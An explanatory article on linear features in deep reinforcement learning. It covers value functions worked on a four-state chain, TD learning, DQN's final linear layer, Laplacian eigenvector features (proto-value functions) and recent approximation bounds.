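# Linear Features in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Value Functions, Laplacian Eigenvectors and Successor Features

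## What are linear features, and where does a deep network have them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value function, which assigns to each state the total reward the agent can expect from then on. In a small problem the agent can store one value per state in a table. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, so the agent needs a formula. The simplest useful formula is a weighted sum of features, which are a fixed number of quantities computed from the state.

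For decades, researchers designed features by hand or derived them from how states connect to one another. Deep neural networks now learn features from raw input such as pixels. The usual value network ends in a linear layer, so everything before that layer is a feature map, and theory built for fixed features applies at least in part. It is unclear how much of the theory applies, because the network keeps changing its features while it fits the final layer's weights.

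### Values on a four-state chain

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Averaging the transition probabilities over the policy's choices gives the transition matrix P^π, which has a row for each current state and a column for each next state, with each row summing to 1.

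A very small example makes these objects concrete. Four states stand in a row, and the agent can step left or right. A step off either end leaves it where it was. State 4 pays a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there and the other states pay nothing, so the reward vector is r = (0, 0, 0, 1). The discount factor is 0.9. If the policy picks left or right with equal probability, the agent performs a random walk that stays put with probability 1/2 at each end:

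```
        1/2  1/2   0    0
P^π =   1/2   0   1/2   0
         0   1/2   0   1/2
         0    0   1/2  1/2
```

The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s: the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. Splitting off the first term gives the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For all states at once, with V^π and r as columns of numbers, this reads

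V^π = r + γP^π V^π.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP^π)V^π = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V^π = (I − γP^π)^-1 r.

The matrix (I − γP^π)^-1, called the resolvent, exists whenever γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, whose terms shrink like the powers of γ. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 on the chain. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that this number, the effective horizon, is also the factor by which the resolvent can magnify an error in the rewards.

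From state 1, the discounted visits to the four states are 3.97, 2.63, 1.87 and 1.53. Since only state 4 gives a reward, V^π is the fourth column of the resolvent, (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97). The Bellman equation holds at state 3, for example, where 0.9 times the average of 1.87 and 3.97 is 2.63.

The random walk is a poor policy here. An agent that always moves right earns 1 per step forever once it reaches state 4, so that state is worth 10. Each earlier state is worth 0.9 times the state to its right, which gives values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for states 1 to 4. No policy does better from any state, so these values form the optimal value function V*.

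An agent without a model of the environment usually chooses actions by estimating action values Q(s, a) instead of state values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In state 3, under the best policy, stepping right has value 9 and stepping left has value 7.29. The algebra is the same as for state values, with state-action pairs in place of states.

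### What a set of features can express

A feature map φ assigns d numbers to each state. Stacking them gives the feature matrix Φ, also called the representation, with one row per state and one column per feature. A linear estimate of the value function is Φw, where w is a vector of d weights. The span of the features is the set of all functions of the state that can be written as Φw for some w.

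There is a useful picture of this. A value function on n states is a list of n numbers, and so a point in n-dimensional space. With three states that is ordinary space, and two features span a flat plane through the origin. Changing the weights slides the estimate around within the plane, but no weights will lift it off. The true V^π usually sits somewhere above or below, and the closest the agent can get is the point at the foot of the perpendicular. That point is the least-squares projection of V^π, with weights

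w = (ΦᵀΦ)^-1 Φᵀ V^π

provided that no feature is a combination of the others. The error that remains is perpendicular to every feature.

Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, consider the value functions of all policies. Together these form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and possibly dents, and the plane spanned by the features cuts through it. The value function furthest from this plane is the one the features approximate worst.

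On the chain, we could use two features, a constant 1 and the position (1, 2, 3 or 4). Their span is the set of all straight lines along the chain. The best line through V^π takes the values 1.29, 2.10, 2.90 and 3.71, and it misses the true value by between 0.22 and 0.28 in each state because V^π is curved. Replacing position with distance from the right-hand end would change both weights but not the estimate, because the two pairs of features have the same span. For this reason, most of the theory is about spans rather than individual features.

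The projection also depends on how the states are weighted. Bellemare and colleagues weight all states equally. Weighting them by how often the policy visits them instead changes which direction counts as perpendicular, so the approximation fits common states more closely. In Rawat's example, a machine is either good or worn, with true values 5.34 and 4.31. The single feature, deliberately a bad one, equals 1 when the machine is good and 2.1 when it is worn, so its span is a line in the plane. With visit weights of two thirds and one third, the nearest point on that line is (3.08, 6.47), which wrongly ranks the worn state above the good one.

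### Learning the weights by temporal differences

An agent cannot project V^π onto its features directly because it does not know V^π. It observes only transitions, each consisting of a state s, a reward r and a next state s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses each transition to move the estimate at s part of the way towards a target, which is r plus γ times the current estimate at s′.

Suppose all four estimates on the chain start at zero and each update closes half the gap between an estimate and its target. The agent spends a step in state 4 and receives a reward of 1, so the target is 1 and the estimate at state 4 rises to 0.5. Later the agent steps from state 3 to state 4. The reward is 0, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the estimate at state 3 rises to 0.225. It rises even though state 3 gives no reward, because its target depends on the estimate at state 4. Learning one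 estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

With features, the update changes the weights:

w ← w + α [r + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw] φ(s),

where α is the step size and the bracket is the TD error. This looks like gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it leaves something out. The weights appear in the target too, and the update treats the target as a constant. Programmers do this with an operation called a stop-gradient, and TD is accordingly a "semi-gradient" method. Without the stop-gradient, the update would also drag the estimate at s′ towards the estimate at s, bending the better-informed number to suit the worse one. The price is that the update no longer follows the gradient of the error it appears to reduce, and for some combinations of features and data it diverges.

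Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, write the averaged version of this loss as the squared length of

r + SG[γP^π Φw] − Φw,

with SG for the stop-gradient. In the linear regime Φ stays fixed and only w moves. In deep reinforcement learning both move at once, driven by the same loss.

### The last layer of a deep network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent trained to play seven Atari games from the screen. The network's input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The input passes through two convolutional layers and then a hidden layer of 256 units. The output layer is linear and has one output per action, so one pass through the network gives the values of all actions.

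The output for action a is therefore a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in the last hidden layer:

Q(s, a) = φ(s)ᵀw_a.

Here φ(s) is the activity of the last hidden layer in state s, and w_a is the column of output weights for action a. This linear form is exact because the output layer is linear, however complex the computation in the earlier layers. Bellemare and colleagues call the arrangement a two-part approximation, made up of a mapping from states to features, which may be nonlinear, and a linear mapping from features to values.

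The output layer is much smaller than the rest of the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of the larger DQN network, whose last hidden layer has 512 units. Counting weights from that list gives about 1.7 million parameters for a game with 18 actions, of which only about 9,000 are in the output layer.

Other agents use an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate their value. A critic usually takes the action as an input and has a single output, so its features describe a state-action pair and the same weight vector is used for all actions. DQN's features can also be written as state-action features, using a longer vector with one block per action. The block for the given action contains φ(s), and the other blocks contain zeros.

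In *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Zahavy and colleagues (2017) trained DQN but paused every 500,000 steps to freeze the features and recompute the output weights by least squares on the agent's stored experience. Without a further constraint, this made the agent worse. The features were mostly zeros (96% after training on Breakout), which left the least-squares problem badly conditioned. When they added a penalty for moving away from the weights DQN had already found, the hybrid performed significantly better than plain DQN on five Atari games. They traced most of the gain to the large batch of data used in each least-squares step. The experiment is good evidence that the last layer can be handled as a linear problem, but weaker evidence that linear theory explains the rest of the network.

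DQN-style agents normally compute their targets from an older copy of the whole network, called the target network, which doubles the memory they need. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) kept an old copy of only the last linear layer and shared everything below it. They then added more linear output layers on the same features, each learning the Bellman target computed from the one before. On 15 Atari games, removing the target network altogether reduced performance, averaged over training, by about 10%. With nine learned output layers, the agent outperformed the version with a full target network by 6%. With 49, performance fell slightly, and Vincent and colleagues conjecture that the shared features were not rich enough to express that many successive value functions linearly.

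The two-part view needs some care with current agents. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent that learns an embedding of state and action meant to have an approximately linear relationship with value. Because the relationship is only approximate, MR.Q feeds the embedding to a non-linear value network. If that network ends in a linear layer, as most do, the features that are linear in the strict sense are in its last hidden layer rather than in the embedding.

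### A perfect feature that is nearly useless

If the only aim is to represent V^π for one policy and one reward function, a single feature, φ(s) = V^π(s) with weight 1, does so exactly. Bellemare and colleagues call this the "value-as-feature" representation and reject it as unsatisfying because they think a representation should serve a broader goal, such as finding a good policy or transferring to a new task.

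The table illustrates the objection on the chain. It compares how well this one feature and a pair of features, the constant and the position, fit three value functions: the original, the value of always moving right, and the value of the random walk when the reward moves from state 4 to state 1. Each entry lists values for states 1 to 4 in order, and the fits are least-squares projections.

| Value function | True values | Best fit from constant and position | Best fit from the single feature V^π |
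|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, reward in state 4 | 1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97 | 1.29, 2.10, 2.90, 3.71 | 1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97 |
| Always right, reward in state 4 | 7.29, 8.10, 9.00, 10.00 | 7.24, 8.15, 9.05, 9.95 | 4.82, 5.89, 8.27, 12.48 |
| Random walk, reward in state 1 | 3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53 | 3.71, 2.90, 2.10, 1.29 | 1.18, 1.44, 2.03, 3.06 |

The single feature fits the first row exactly and the others badly. When the reward moves to state 1, the fitted values still rise towards state 4, so an agent that followed them would walk away from the reward. The middle row is perhaps more worrying because the reward there has not changed. An agent that improves its policy as it learns has to evaluate a series of policies, and a feature tailored to the first will not fit the later ones.

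A deep network has the same problem. A game with 18 actions has 18 optimal action-value functions of the state, so 18 of the network's 512 features could represent them exactly. Fitting those values barely constrains the other 494. What those features represent must come from the course of training or from extra predictions that the network's designers make it learn.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

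In V^π = (I − γP^π)^-1 r, the reward r may change from task to task, but for a given policy the resolvent (I − γP^π)^-1 does not. Features taken from the resolvent, or from P^π itself, do not depend on any particular reward, so they may remain useful when the task changes. They can be extracted as eigenvectors or singular vectors.

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a non-zero vector v that A only rescales, so Av = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. The constant vector is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, with eigenvalue 1, because each row sums to 1 and so averaging a constant function over next states returns the same constant. Symmetric matrices, such as the transition matrix of the random walk on the chain, have a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

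Many transition matrices are not symmetric, and some have fewer independent eigenvectors than states. The matrix for always moving right has only two for its four states. Every matrix A, however, has singular vectors. These are two sets of perpendicular unit vectors, v₁, v₂, … and u₁, u₂, …, paired so that Avᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, with scaling factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Keeping only the k pairs with the largest factors gives the best rank-k approximation to A in the least-squares sense. For a symmetric matrix, the singular vectors can be taken to be the eigenvectors, up to sign, and the factors are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

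## Why use the eigenvectors of the state graph as features?

An eigenvector of P^π is a pattern over the states that averaging over next states only rescales. If P^π v = λv, then (I − γP^π)v = (1 − γλ)v, and applying the resolvent to both sides gives

(I − γP^π)^-1 v = v / (1 − γλ).

Every eigenvector of P^π with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of the resolvent, with weight 1/(1 − γλ). This is because each further step into the future multiplies the eigenvector by γλ, and the sum 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … equals 1/(1 − γλ). Eigenvectors that one step barely changes have λ near 1 and a large weight. Those that flip sign from one state to the next have a negative λ and a weight below 1.

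When P^π is symmetric, any reward vector can be written as a sum of its orthogonal eigenvectors, r = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ. The value function is the same sum with each αᵢ multiplied by 1/(1 − γλᵢ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. The agent cannot know the αᵢ before it sees rewards, but it can compute these factors from the transitions alone. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) therefore recommends keeping the eigenvectors with the largest factors.

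### The chain, taken apart

These are the eigenvectors and weights for the random walk on the four-state chain, with γ = 0.9 and each eigenvector scaled to length 1.

| Eigenvalue of P^π | Eigenvector, states 1 to 4 | Resolvent weight | Coefficient in r | Coefficient in V^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.707 | −0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65 | 2.75 | 0.65 | 1.80 |
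| 0 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.707 | −0.27, 0.65, −0.65, 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the squared coefficients in a column add up to the squared norm of that vector. The top two eigenvectors alone miss 32% of the reward's squared norm but only 1% of the value function's. This makes them look slightly better than they are, because most of V^π's squared norm comes from its average of 2.5, which any feature set with a constant would capture. Without the constant part of each vector, the figures are 43% and 8%.

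The resulting estimate is (1.33, 2.01, 2.99, 3.67). Its total squared error is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 of the straight line that the constant and the position gave earlier. On a chain, position is already a good coordinate, so an eigenvector adds little.

The gap between reward and value also depends on γ. With γ = 0.5 the weights are much closer together, and the same two eigenvectors miss 13% of the value function. The method fails for some rewards. If the reward is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is the third eigenvector up to scale, then V^π equals the reward and the top two eigenvectors capture none of it. Mahadevan and Maggioni discuss a counterexample of this type by Marek Petrik, which they consider somewhat pathological, and they leave it to experiment whether such rewards occur in more natural problems.

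### Laplacians and smoothness

For larger problems it helps to think of the states as a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two states if the agent can step between them. A symmetric matrix W holds the edge weights, and a diagonal matrix D holds each state's degree, the sum of its row in W. Mahadevan (2009), in *Learning Representation and Control in Markov Decision Processes*, sets three versions of the graph Laplacian side by side:

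| Laplacian | Definition | Range of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | L = D − W | 0 to twice the largest degree |
| Normalised | I − D^-1/2 W D^-1/2 | 0 to 2 |
| Random-walk | I − D^-1 W | 0 to 2 |

The matrix D^-1 W is the transition matrix of an agent that picks among a state's edges in proportion to their weights. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − λ of the random-walk Laplacian, so the largest eigenvalues of the matrix correspond to the smallest of the Laplacian. The normalised Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the random-walk Laplacian and is symmetric, which makes the computation easier. Its eigenvectors are those of the random-walk Laplacian with each entry multiplied by the square root of the state's degree. On the chain, if we give each end state a loop of weight 1 for the step that leaves the agent in place, every degree is 2. The normalised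 and random-walk Laplacians are then I − P^π, the combinatorial Laplacian is 2(I − P^π), and all three have the eigenvectors in the table above.

What the Laplacian measures is easiest to see from its quadratic form. For any function f of the state,

fᵀLf = sum over edges (u, v) of w(u, v) [f(u) − f(v)]².

This is small when f changes little across each edge. For an eigenvector of length 1 it equals the eigenvalue, so on the chain it is 0 for the constant eigenvector, 0.59 for the second, and 3.41 for the last, which changes sign at every step. Among all sets of k perpendicular unit vectors, the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues have the smallest total of this quantity. Value functions also tend to change little across edges, since the Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states it leads to.

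Smoothness here depends on the graph's edges, not physical distance. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be a few centimetres apart and have very different values, but the difference adds nothing to the quadratic form because no edge joins them. If two rooms are joined by one doorway, a function that is constant within each room but different between them changes only at the doorway, so its quadratic form is small. The second eigenvector has roughly this shape, and its sign splits the states into the two rooms. The Cheeger inequality makes the link between bottlenecks and small eigenvalues precise. If h is the smallest ratio, over all ways of cutting the graph in two, of the number of edges cut to the total degree of the smaller side, then the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian lies between h²/2 and 2h, so a narrow bottleneck guarantees a small eigenvalue.

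Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, gave the smoothest eigenvectors that name because he saw them as building blocks for all the value functions on a state space. In a deterministic grid of three rooms with 1,260 states, a least-squares fit with 10 of these eigenvectors roughly matched the optimal value function, and a fit with 20 matched it fairly accurately. The test used the complete graph and the true values, so it measured only how well the features can represent the value function.

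### Representation policy iteration

An agent that starts with neither the graph nor the values has to learn both. Mahadevan and Maggioni's algorithm for this is representation policy iteration. Their first example is a grid of 100 cells, of which 43 are wall and 57 are reachable, including a single doorway between two rooms. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, the reward is 100 in the far corner and γ is 0.8. The steps are:

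1. The agent acts at random for 50 episodes of at most 100 steps and stores every transition, 3,463 of them in this run.
2. The algorithm joins two states by an edge of weight 1 if one followed the other in the data.
3. It computes the normalised Laplacian of this graph and its 20 smoothest eigenvectors, which become the columns of Φ.
4. It gives each of the four actions its own block of these features, as in the state-action form of DQN's features, which makes 80 in all.
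5. It fits the weights by least-squares policy iteration, a method due to Lagoudakis and Parr. For the current policy π, this solves Aw = b, where A is the sum over stored transitions of φ(s, a)[φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ and b is the sum of φ(s, a)r. The solution is the w at which the TD updates over the whole data set cancel out. The policy then switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and the fit starts again, until w stops changing.
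6. Optionally, the agent gathers more data with the new policy and returns to step 2.

Rewards enter only at step 5. An agent with a new goal in the same rooms can keep its eigenvectors and repeat the fit.

In the two rooms, about 20 eigenvectors per action were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, averaged over 10 runs, and 35 were only marginally better. With 25, the agent closely matched the performance of one that stored a separate value for every state, though this is a modest compression because only 57 states were reachable. Polynomials and radial basis functions (bumps centred on chosen points) did considerably worse, but they were at a disadvantage because their only input was the state's number from 1 to 100, and cells that are neighbours in one direction have numbers ten apart. Mahadevan and Maggioni note that they tested particular settings of these features, not what such features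 can do in general.

The 50-state chain in Mahadevan's 2005 paper is a fairer test because each state's number is its position in the chain. The agent had 10,000 random transitions and earned rewards in states 10 and 41. The table gives the size of the final policy's error compared with the optimal policy, averaged over five runs.

| Features | About 5 | About 15 | About 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-value functions | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
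| Radial basis functions | 20.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Polynomials | 4.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 |

The learned features never failed badly, while each hand-designed set did at some size. At their best sizes, the radial basis functions did almost as well as the learned features.

A much larger test was the "Blockers" game, in which three agents cooperate to reach the top row of a 10 by 10 grid while two opponents move along that row to stop them. It has more than a million states, far too many to compute the eigenvectors directly. But when a state consists of separate parts, such as the positions of the three agents, the full combinatorial Laplacian is a sum of the Laplacians of the parts. Its eigenvectors are then products of the parts' eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are sums of theirs, so Mahadevan and Maggioni could work with 100 by 100 matrices. With 100 features each, radial basis functions learned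 faster, but the products of eigenvectors led to a substantially better policy, even though interior walls kept the game from fitting the product structure exactly.

Mahadevan and Maggioni also tested proto-value functions on three standard control problems with continuous states. On the inverted pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pole upright, it reached the target of 3,000 steps after about 20 episodes with 15 proto-value functions, and took roughly twice as long with 10 to 17 radial basis functions. On the mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the agent learned faster with 25 proto-value functions than with 13 radial basis functions, but ended at about the same performance with both. They call these comparisons suggestive because they tuned the widths of the radial basis functions but not their centres.

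Some results are hard to reconcile with the theory. On the Acrobot, a two-link swinging robot, 50 eigenvectors did significantly worse than either 25 or 100, and on the pendulum 10 beat 30, although adding eigenvectors should never worsen a least-squares fit to a known function. The normalised Laplacian was better than the combinatorial one on the Acrobot and the mountain car, but worse on the pendulum. Fitting weights from limited data while improving the policy seems to introduce errors that the argument from resolvent weights leaves out.

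### States the agent has not seen

In a continuous space the agent never visits exactly the same state twice, so the graph has to be built from distances between sampled states. Mahadevan and Maggioni connect each state to its nearest neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance, and then symmetrise the weights. On the Acrobot, angles near 0 and near 2π describe almost the same pose. Ignoring this gave significantly poorer results, so they replaced each angle with its sine and cosine. The method therefore still relies on some human knowledge of the state space, although less than hand-built features do.

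The eigenvectors then have values only at the sampled states. To extend them, Mahadevan and Maggioni use the Nyström method, which rearranges the eigenvector equation. On the chain, averaging the second eigenvector over the neighbours of state 2 gives (−0.653 + 0.271)/2 = −0.191, and dividing by the eigenvalue 0.707 gives −0.271, the eigenvector's own value at state 2. The same recipe works for a state x outside the sample. For the normalised Laplacian it is

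vᵢ(x) = 1/(1 − λᵢ) × sum over neighbours y of w(x, y) vᵢ(y) / √(d(x)d(y)),

where λᵢ is now the Laplacian's eigenvalue and d is the degree. The division is safe for smooth eigenvectors, where 1 − λᵢ is near 1. It magnifies errors as 1 − λᵢ approaches 0, and the third eigenvector of the chain, for which it is exactly 0, has no such extension at all.

Building the eigenvectors from fewer states than are used to learn the policy saves a good deal of computation. In the mountain car task, around 700 states were enough to build the eigenvectors, while learning a nearly optimal policy usually took more than 7,000. The procedure still has to store the sampled states and search them for neighbours. Later work avoids this by training a neural network to output the eigenvectors directly.

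### When steps cannot be reversed

So far the transitions have been symmetric, but for most policies they are not. P^π can then have complex eigenvalues or too few eigenvectors to form a basis, as with the policy that always moves right. Mahadevan and Maggioni avoid this by ignoring direction and connecting two states if the agent moved between them either way. On the chain, the policy that always moves right then yields the same combinatorial Laplacian as the random walk. The features are easy to compute, but they are no longer eigenvectors of P^π, the matrix that determines the agent's values.

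Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*, keeps more of the information. Let μ be the stationary distribution, the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state, and let M be the diagonal matrix with μ on its diagonal. Her Laplacian is

I − (M^1/2 P M^-1/2 + M^-1/2 Pᵀ M^1/2)/2.

It is symmetric for any P, but the formula needs every μ(s) to be positive. An agent that always moves right eventually reaches state 4 and stays there, so μ is zero in every other state and the formula can't be used. It can be used if the agent restarts from time to time and we count the restarts as transitions.

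Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same object in a form that is easier to interpret:

L = I − (P + M^-1 Pᵀ M)/2.

The matrix M^-1 Pᵀ M describes the process run backwards in time. Its entry for s and s′ is μ(s′)P(s′, s)/μ(s), the probability that an agent now in s has just come from s′. So L averages the forward chain with its time-reversal. It has the same eigenvalues as Chung's matrix, and its eigenvectors differ only by the factor M^-1/2. The constant function again has eigenvalue 0, and the quadratic form with respect to μ is

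fᵀMLf = ½ × sum over s and s′ of μ(s)P(s, s′)[f(s) − f(s′)]²,

which is half the average squared change in f over one step of the agent's experience.

If the agent on the chain steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, in the long run it spends 1/85, 4/85, 16/85 and 64/85 of its time in states 1 to 4. P is no longer symmetric, but the agent crosses each edge equally often in both directions, so the reversed chain is the same as the forward one, L is I − P, and the resolvent weights still apply. On a one-way ring of four states, by contrast, P has complex eigenvalues, and averaging it with its reversal gives an ordinary random walk around the ring. With a reward of 1 in state 4 and γ = 0.9, the values on the one-way ring are 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91. The sharpest change is between states 4 and 1, which the averaged Laplacian treats like any other pair of neighbours.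 Averaging guarantees real, smooth features, but the resolvent weights no longer apply.

It is not settled how much this matters in practice. Mahadevan and Maggioni mention an early study with two one-way doors between the rooms. Features from the directed Laplacian did significantly better there than features from the undirected one for some goal locations, such as those near a door.

Giorgi and colleagues also found that the symmetrised formula is easy to misread. Wu and colleagues, who introduced neural approximations of the Laplacian in 2019, had defined the Laplacian on a space of functions whose inner product already includes μ. Gomez and colleagues (2024) wrote the general case in their main text as I − (P + Pᵀ)/2. For the rightward-drifting agent, the rows of (P + Pᵀ)/2 sum to 0.7, 1, 1 and 1.3, so the constant function is not an eigenvector. Touati and colleagues (2023) printed I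 − (PM^-1 + M^-1 Pᵀ)/2, which is right in Wu's function space but wrong as an ordinary matrix. In the same example, the first row of (PM^-1 + M^-1 Pᵀ)/2 sums to 34. Giorgi and colleagues think both slips were probably harmless. The training objectives recover the correct eigenvectors from sampled transitions regardless of which formula a paper prints, and Gomez and colleagues mostly studied cases with a uniform μ and gave a correct version in their appendix.

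### How the data-gathering policy shapes the features

Mahadevan's 2005 paper presents proto-value functions as independent of the exploration policy. This is true for a graph whose edges all have weight 1 once the agent has tried every edge, because the number of times it used each edge doesn't affect the graph. Trying every edge can be difficult, however. On the mountain car, starting every random walk from rest at the bottom of the valley gave poorer results than starting there with random velocities. In continuous spaces, the density of the samples also affects the Laplacian unless the weights correct for it.

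Chung's Laplacian depends on the policy through both P and μ. For the agent that drifts right on the chain, the second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.46, 0.07, −0.06), compared with (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1) for the random walk. The drifting agent spends about 6% of its time in states 1 and 2 combined, but most of the variation in its eigenvector is at that end of the chain, and the eigenvector is nearly flat between states 3 and 4. Visits can be far more uneven than this. Chung describes a one-way cycle with an extra edge from each node back to the start, on which the stationary probability halves with every node. The data an agent needs there would grow exponentially with the number of states.

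Some dependence on the policy can be useful when there is only one task. Mahadevan and Maggioni gathered new samples with the best policy found so far, returning to random actions whenever the latest policy had not improved on it. Combined with shorter rounds of data collection, this significantly sped up learning on all three continuous problems. They kept the old samples so that the eigenvectors would not fit only a narrow region of the state space. They left open whether an agent that relied on data from its own policy might start to oscillate.

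## How much of a value function do a few eigenvectors capture?

On the chain, two eigenvectors leave out only 1% of the squared norm of V^π. This was easy to calculate because the chain is small enough to solve exactly. In a larger problem, calculating the error would require already knowing the values, so a bound that depends only on the transitions and the reward would help. Two papers from 2026 give such bounds, one for the values of a fixed policy and one for V*.

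### A bound for a fixed policy

The first bound, by Giorgi and colleagues, is for average-reward problems, which have no discount factor. The value of a state is then the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed the policy's long-run average. The random walk on the chain has an average reward of 1/4 per step, so the centred reward r̄ is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75). The values solve v = r̄ + P^π v and average zero, which gives v = (−1.25, −0.75, 0.25, 1.75). The discounted values for γ = 0.9 have a similar shape. Subtracting their average of 2.5 gives (−0.97, −0.63, 0.13, 1.47).

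From here on, λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … are the eigenvalues of the Laplacian that averages the chain with its time-reversal, so the smoothest eigenvectors have the smallest eigenvalues and λ₁ = 0 belongs to the constant. If v̂ is the best fit to v from k learned features, the theorem states that

‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖ / √(λ₂ λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖ √(2ε / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)),

where the norms weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The first term bounds the truncation error, the cost of dropping all but k eigenvectors. It shrinks as k grows, because λₖ₊₁ is the smallest eigenvalue the agent has thrown away. It also contains λ₂, which measures how well connected the state graph is.

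With two eigenvectors on the chain, λ₂ = 0.293, λ₃ = 1 and ‖r̄‖² = 0.1875, so the bound on the squared truncation error is 0.1875/0.293 = 0.64. The actual squared error is 0.069. Most of the gap arises because the proof divides the quadratic form of the whole of v by λₖ₊₁, although only the discarded part of v contributes to the error. Subtracting the kept eigenvectors' contribution to the quadratic form first lowers the bound to 0.073.

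The second term accounts for errors in the features. A neural network trained to output the eigenvectors will not match them exactly, and ε is the amount by which its features' total quadratic form exceeds the smallest possible total, λ₁ + … + λₖ. The effect of ε on the error depends on the gap λₖ₊₁ − λₖ. On the chain the gap is 0.707, so an ε of 0.01 adds at most 0.19 to the unsquared error, compared with 0.26 from truncation.

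If the gap is zero, the term is infinite, because the agent has no basis for choosing between the tied eigenvectors. On an empty square grid, for example, the pattern that varies from left to right and the one that varies from top to bottom have the same eigenvalue but are perpendicular, and an agent with room for only one could pick either. Giorgi and colleagues prove a fallback result for such ties that counts only the eigenvectors below the tie. On the square grid with k = 2, only the constant eigenvector counts.

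They tested the theory on 15 by 15 grids with between 1 and 50 walls, each blocking one passage while leaving every cell reachable. The agent moved at random, earned +1 for reaching the goal in a corner and −1 for every other step, and restarted in a random cell. With 20 features, the error rose with the number of walls for both exact and learned eigenvectors, and was always somewhat higher for the learned ones. They computed the weights by exact projection, so the results don't include the error from fitting weights to samples.

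### Do bottlenecks hurt?

For policies whose steps are equally likely in both directions, the coefficient of v on each eigenvector is the reward's coefficient divided by the eigenvalue. The truncation error is therefore at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which does not depend on λ₂. The theorem and the grids both suggest that poor connectivity makes values hard to approximate, but I think this is only partly right, at least for these policies.

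We can check this by narrowing the middle of the chain, so that the agent crosses between states 2 and 3 with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5 and otherwise stays put. Then λ₂ falls to 0.0099, and the theorem's bound on the squared error rises from 0.64 to 18.9, but the actual squared error rises only from 0.069 to 0.12. The values also grow to about −25 on the left and +25 on the right, so the share of v's squared norm that the features miss falls from 5% to 0.02%. The second eigenvector now captures the difference between the two sides almost perfectly, and that difference accounts for nearly all of v.

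Bottlenecks substantially worsen the approximation when there are more of them than the kept eigenvectors can describe. If a graph can be split into k + 1 rooms by cutting relatively few edges, λₖ₊₁ is small, and the first eigenvector the agent drops is one that separates rooms. The grid experiment does not distinguish this case from one with fewer bottlenecks because, ignoring restarts, adding a wall can only lower the Laplacian's eigenvalues, so λ₂₁ falls along with λ₂.

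### A bound for the best policy

An agent that wants to act well needs V*, and Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, approach it from the reward. They project the reward r onto the k smoothest eigenvectors, which gives an approximate reward r̂, and compare V* with V*ₖ, the optimal value function for r̂. In every state, the two differ by at most

‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ) √λₖ₊₁).

The numerator measures how much the reward differs between neighboring states in the graph. When P^π is symmetric, ‖r‖_G² is the Laplacian's quadratic form, rᵀLr. The proof first bounds the error in the reward by ‖r‖_G/√λₖ₊₁. An error of that size in every reward changes the discounted return by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much under any policy.

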